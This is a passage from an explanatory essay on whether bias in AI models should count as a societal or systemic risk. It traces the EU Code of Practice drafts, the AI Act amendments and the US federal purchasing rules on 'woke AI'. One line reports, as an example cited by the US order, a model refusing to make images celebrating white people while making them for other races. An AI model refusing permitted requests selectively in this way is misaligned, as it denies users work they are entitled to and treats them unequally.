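Waiting for proof could also be costly. A trial long enough to settle how portrayals affect children would take years, and many of today's pupils would have left school by the time it reported. Acting before the evidence is in makes sense if:

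p × D > C

Here p is the probability that the portrayals do serious social harm, D is the harm that early action would prevent, and C is the burden of acting, including any harm the remedy does. With invented values of 2% for p and 1,000 for D, the expected benefit is 20. That would justify a duty to measure portrayals and publish the results if C were 5, but not a duty to filter every output for stereotypes if C were 50.

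This reasoning is weak because p and D are guesses, and a campaigner can justify almost any measure by raising D. People also tend to forget that remedies can misfire, as Google's did when Gemini drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform. Precaution is a much better argument for cheap, reversible steps, such as measurement, than for controls on content.

### Reasons against it

A demeaning portrayal denies people equal standing, which wrongs them however they respond. If regulators ranked biases by how much unrest they might cause, they would act on a demeaning portrayal of a large, well-organised minority and ignore the same portrayal of a few thousand scattered people who never protest.

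This is a good objection to defining societal risk by unrest, but the category can be defined differently. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk, its version of societal risk, by several kinds of harm, and lists fundamental rights separately from "society as a whole". Under that definition, mass discrimination could qualify even if it caused no unrest.

A related worry is that an unjust order can be stable. Racial segregation in the American South lasted for generations, and many local officials saw the sit-ins against it as disorder. An official looking only for instability would have flagged the sit-ins and missed the segregation. Similarly, when British pupils protested in 2020 against the algorithm that had set their exam grades, someone looking only for instability would have noticed the protests but not the unfair grades that prompted them.

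The reply depends on what stability means. If a stable society is one whose institutions can settle conflicts, the pupils' protest was a sign of stability, because the government soon dropped the algorithm's grades. This solves the problem of definition, but there is still a practical danger that a government that dislikes a protest could choose a definition that suits it.

The label could also justify control of speech, because anyone with the power to reduce the societal risk of biased portrayals would have some control over what models may write. The EU's voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models gives this worry some basis. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025), includes "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content" among its examples of risk, and much false content is legal. It also includes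 risks to freedom of expression, so a developer who suppressed lawful opinions to reduce one risk would create another.

Legislators can limit this danger by confining the duty to unlawful discrimination, or by requiring developers only to measure and disclose bias. Disclosure still puts some pressure on developers, but it lets them decide what to do about the bias and lets users choose a different model.

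Finally, a longer list of risks may mean less attention for each. A safety team that spends a month counting the women in generated pictures of surgeons has a month less to check whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The conflict is probably smaller than this example suggests, because the two jobs need different specialists and a paired audit takes fairly few resources.

Some critics think bias is the risk being neglected. In comments on the code's first draft, CDT (2024), a digital-rights organisation, argued that the drafters were giving theoretical threats too much weight because they could be catastrophic, although there was already evidence of serious bias. It asked them to weigh the probability and severity of each risk explicitly. That is sensible advice, but following it wouldn't necessarily move bias up the list. CDT was also writing about the models of 2024, and the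 probability of the other threats has to be judged again for each generation of models.

### How discrimination left the EU's main list

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models. Developers must assess and reduce these models' systemic risks, and the Code of Practice explains how. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a developer has obeyed the Act.

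Independent experts wrote the code in several rounds, and the place of discrimination changed along the way:

| Version | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | A listed systemic risk: large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft, December 2024 | A listed systemic risk: large-scale, illegal discrimination |
| Third draft, March 2025 | One of several "other types of risks" for potential consideration |
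| Final text, July 2025 | An example to consider, with discriminatory bias also a possible source of risk |

Under the first draft, signatories had to base their risk assessments on the main list, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*. CDT wanted that draft to go further and called the words "large-scale" unnecessary.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, kept those words and added "illegal". It gave two examples. In one, many organisations use a model in automated high-stakes decisions. In the other, companies build many products on one model, and all the products inherit the same illegal pattern. The entry excluded intentional misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression.

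Even the strongest version of the entry mainly covered allocative harm. It probably would not have covered a chatbot whose stories kept naming the struggling pupil Maria, because no law forbids such stories. People who want the EU to treat portrayals as a systemic risk would need something broader than the entry the drafters later removed.

The removal came in Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They said they had narrowed the main list to risks specific to the most advanced models' capabilities. They still considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt with them better.

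The final code has four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For each of these, every signatory has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory has to add safeguards and assess the risk again.

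The code sets a lighter procedure for discrimination. When signatories list the risks their model might pose, they must draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic. A developer who concludes that discrimination is not systemic has no further duty under the code to test for it. Critics call the assessment optional, which fairly describes the result, although signatories do have to consider discrimination.

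Bias can still fall under the specified risks. Harmful manipulation, for example, includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, so a campaign that used a model to frighten a minority away from voting could count. An unintended stereotype would not qualify, because the definition requires a strategic attempt to distort what people believe or do.

### A risk specific to advanced capabilities

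The drafters' decision rests on the Act's definition of systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues divide it into three conditions, all of which a risk has to meet:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
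- The impact can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

A bias in a widely used model plainly meets the last condition and could well meet the second. The first is more difficult to meet. GPT-3.5 produced stereotypes, and so did image search engines years earlier, so it is hard to argue that stereotyping is specific to the most advanced models. Serious help with building a weapon meets that condition more easily, because weaker models can't give much of it.

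Several legislators who had negotiated the Act, from parties of the left and right, protested to the Commission after the third draft. They said they had never intended to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. In their view, the drafters had confused two steps. Capability helps determine which models belong in the regulated class. Once a model is included, its developer should have to assess every serious risk it poses, including those that simpler models also pose.

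CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) makes much the same argument. It adds that the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk, and that this risk is supposed to grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

Both sides have some support in the Act's text. The drafters' first condition reflects the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in the Act's own definition. But the preamble mentions discrimination, which would be odd if that condition excluded it altogether. In EU law, a preamble helps to interpret the articles but cannot override them, which slightly favours the drafters. A binding answer would have to come from the EU's Court of Justice.

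CDT also argues that discrimination would pass even the strict test. It cites research on dialect that found larger models processed African American English better but showed more prejudice against it in their outputs. This evidence is relevant but covers one kind of bias in older models. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, one of the smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, had the largest racial gap, so bias does not generally increase with capability.

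Shared mistakes are a better candidate, since more accurate models made more similar errors in the tests by Kim and colleagues. If this continues, better models will make the same applicant more likely to fail at every employer. That risk would fit the definition because it would grow with capability and spread through the value chain. The second draft at least asked signatories to consider failures caused by widespread reliance on a few models, but the final code's examples do not mention them.

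### Whether other laws fill the gap

Oliver and colleagues named four sources of protection: the AI Act's rules on finished systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT argues that each leaves a gap.

The AI Act's anti-bias duties mostly fall on companies that sell high-risk systems, such as a tool for sorting job applications, rather than on the developer of the underlying model. The seller has to deal only with risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or technical information. CDT thinks bias in another company's model may fall outside this duty. Under the third draft, model developers had to document how they looked for bias in their data but did not have to share this with companies that built products on the model.

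The two platform laws cover even less. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act regulates the largest digital gatekeepers and requires no such assessment. Data protection law matters for privacy, but regulators are still working out how it applies to a trained model.

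CDT somewhat understates what a tool's seller can do. A seller can hide applicants' names, test the finished product and compare several models before choosing one, which would have helped in Rickman's study of care summaries.

But switching models does not help if they all have the same bias. All 19 models in Törnberg's tests rated writers of African American English as less hireable. The most promising way to fix hiring biases is to edit the model's internal processing, but the seller of a hiring tool may not have the access to do that. When only the model's developer can fix a bias, it makes sense to give the developer a duty to fix it. This argument doesn't depend on predicting unrest or on the EU calling the problem a systemic risk.

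### A different bias in the United States

The US government has also made bias in AI a matter of national policy, but its concern is a different kind of bias. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI". Its examples include the altered historical figures and a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races.

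The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Ideological neutrality means that developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

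The European and American approaches overlap more than they appear to. The order's definition of DEI includes discrimination based on race or sex, so a hiring model that favoured Black applicants, as several did slightly in recent audits, could be a problem under both the order and European discrimination law. A false picture of a historical event would also be a problem under both approaches, at least when the user wanted an accurate one.

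They differ more over corrections. The order counts the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a distortion. If a developer adjusted a model to draw more female surgeons, a European campaigner might see a reduced societal risk, while an American official might see a new ideological bias. Removing the penalty for African American English is harder to classify. One official could call it ending racial discrimination, and another could call it distorting the model's assessment of the writing.

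The order also shows how the language of grave risk can serve opposite political aims, as critics of the societal category fear. However, it covers only federal purchases. It says that the government should be hesitant to regulate how private companies' models work, and a company that doesn't sell to federal agencies can ignore it. Developers that do may still find it easier to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain a separate version for the government.

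Detailed guidance followed on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor for at least four things: an acceptable use policy, a document summarising the model or its data, resources on using it properly, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more if they need it, including the results of the vendor's own bias tests. One suggested method is to compare the model's answers to paired prompts on political topics, similar to the paired audits researchers use to study hiring.

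An agency may also ask which changes a developer made to comply with another government's rules. A company that adjusted its model to reduce discrimination, in order to comply with European law, might have to disclose this to an American buyer, who could count it against the model. The guidance does not define such a change as a violation, but developers may become more cautious about making one.

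If a model breaks the principles and the vendor refuses to correct it, the agency can end the contract, and the order requires the vendor to pay for removing the model. The guidance does not apply to national security systems. Agencies have to apply it to image generators only "where practicable", although the order's best-known example was a set of images.

Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms seem fair, because the minimum required documents include no independent test and agencies have to change existing contracts only as far as practicable, ideally before extending them. A vendor's own test is better than none, but the vendor chooses the questions, and a model's measured slant depends heavily on who seems to be asking.

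### What applies now, and what applies later

The American guidance is in force. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists that deadline as passed. Vought set the guidance to lapse in December 2027, two years after its issue, unless the budget office decides otherwise, but the order has no end date.

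In Europe, the final code still separates specified risks from examples. Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, amended the AI Act, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). None of the eight main changes described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) alters the definition of systemic risk or adds discrimination to the specified risks.

The amendments had a larger effect on the rules for high-risk systems, which are the part of the Act most relevant to decisions about individuals. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) names employment and education among the areas these rules cover. The Act's list also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them:

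| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from | Systems already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Employment and education | 2 December 2027 | Covered only if someone substantially modifies them after that date |
| Public services | 2 December 2027 | Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 | Covered only if someone substantially modifies them after that date |

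The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that this had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The delay is defensible, because rules protect few people if nobody knows how to follow them. But it weakens the drafters' reason for taking discrimination off the code's main list, because one of the laws they expected to deal with discrimination will not fully apply until more than two years after the final code.

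One change makes it easier to look for bias in the meantime. Checking whether a tool treats people of different ethnic groups differently often requires data on their ethnicity, which European law protects strictly. Previously, the Act allowed only the makers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose. The amended Act extends the permission to organisations that use those systems, and to makers and users of other AI systems and models. They may use the data only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. For example, they must first consider whether synthetic data would be enough.

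The European Parliament and Council justify this by calling the detection and correction of bias a "substantial public interest". That comes close to recognising bias as a problem for society as a whole, though they make no claim about unrest. But the change only gives permission and, as Orrick points out, does not oblige anyone to test for bias, so developers who don't want to know about bias can choose not to use the data.

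How the rules treat existing systems could matter as much as when they take effect. An employer that starts using a screening tool in November 2027 could keep it outside the high-risk rules for years, provided nobody substantially modifies it. Employers and suppliers will need to know whether replacing the language model inside such a tool counts as a substantial modification. If it does, most tools will come under the rules as their suppliers move to newer models. Otherwise, a tool could stay outside the rules even if a new model reversed the direction of its bias.
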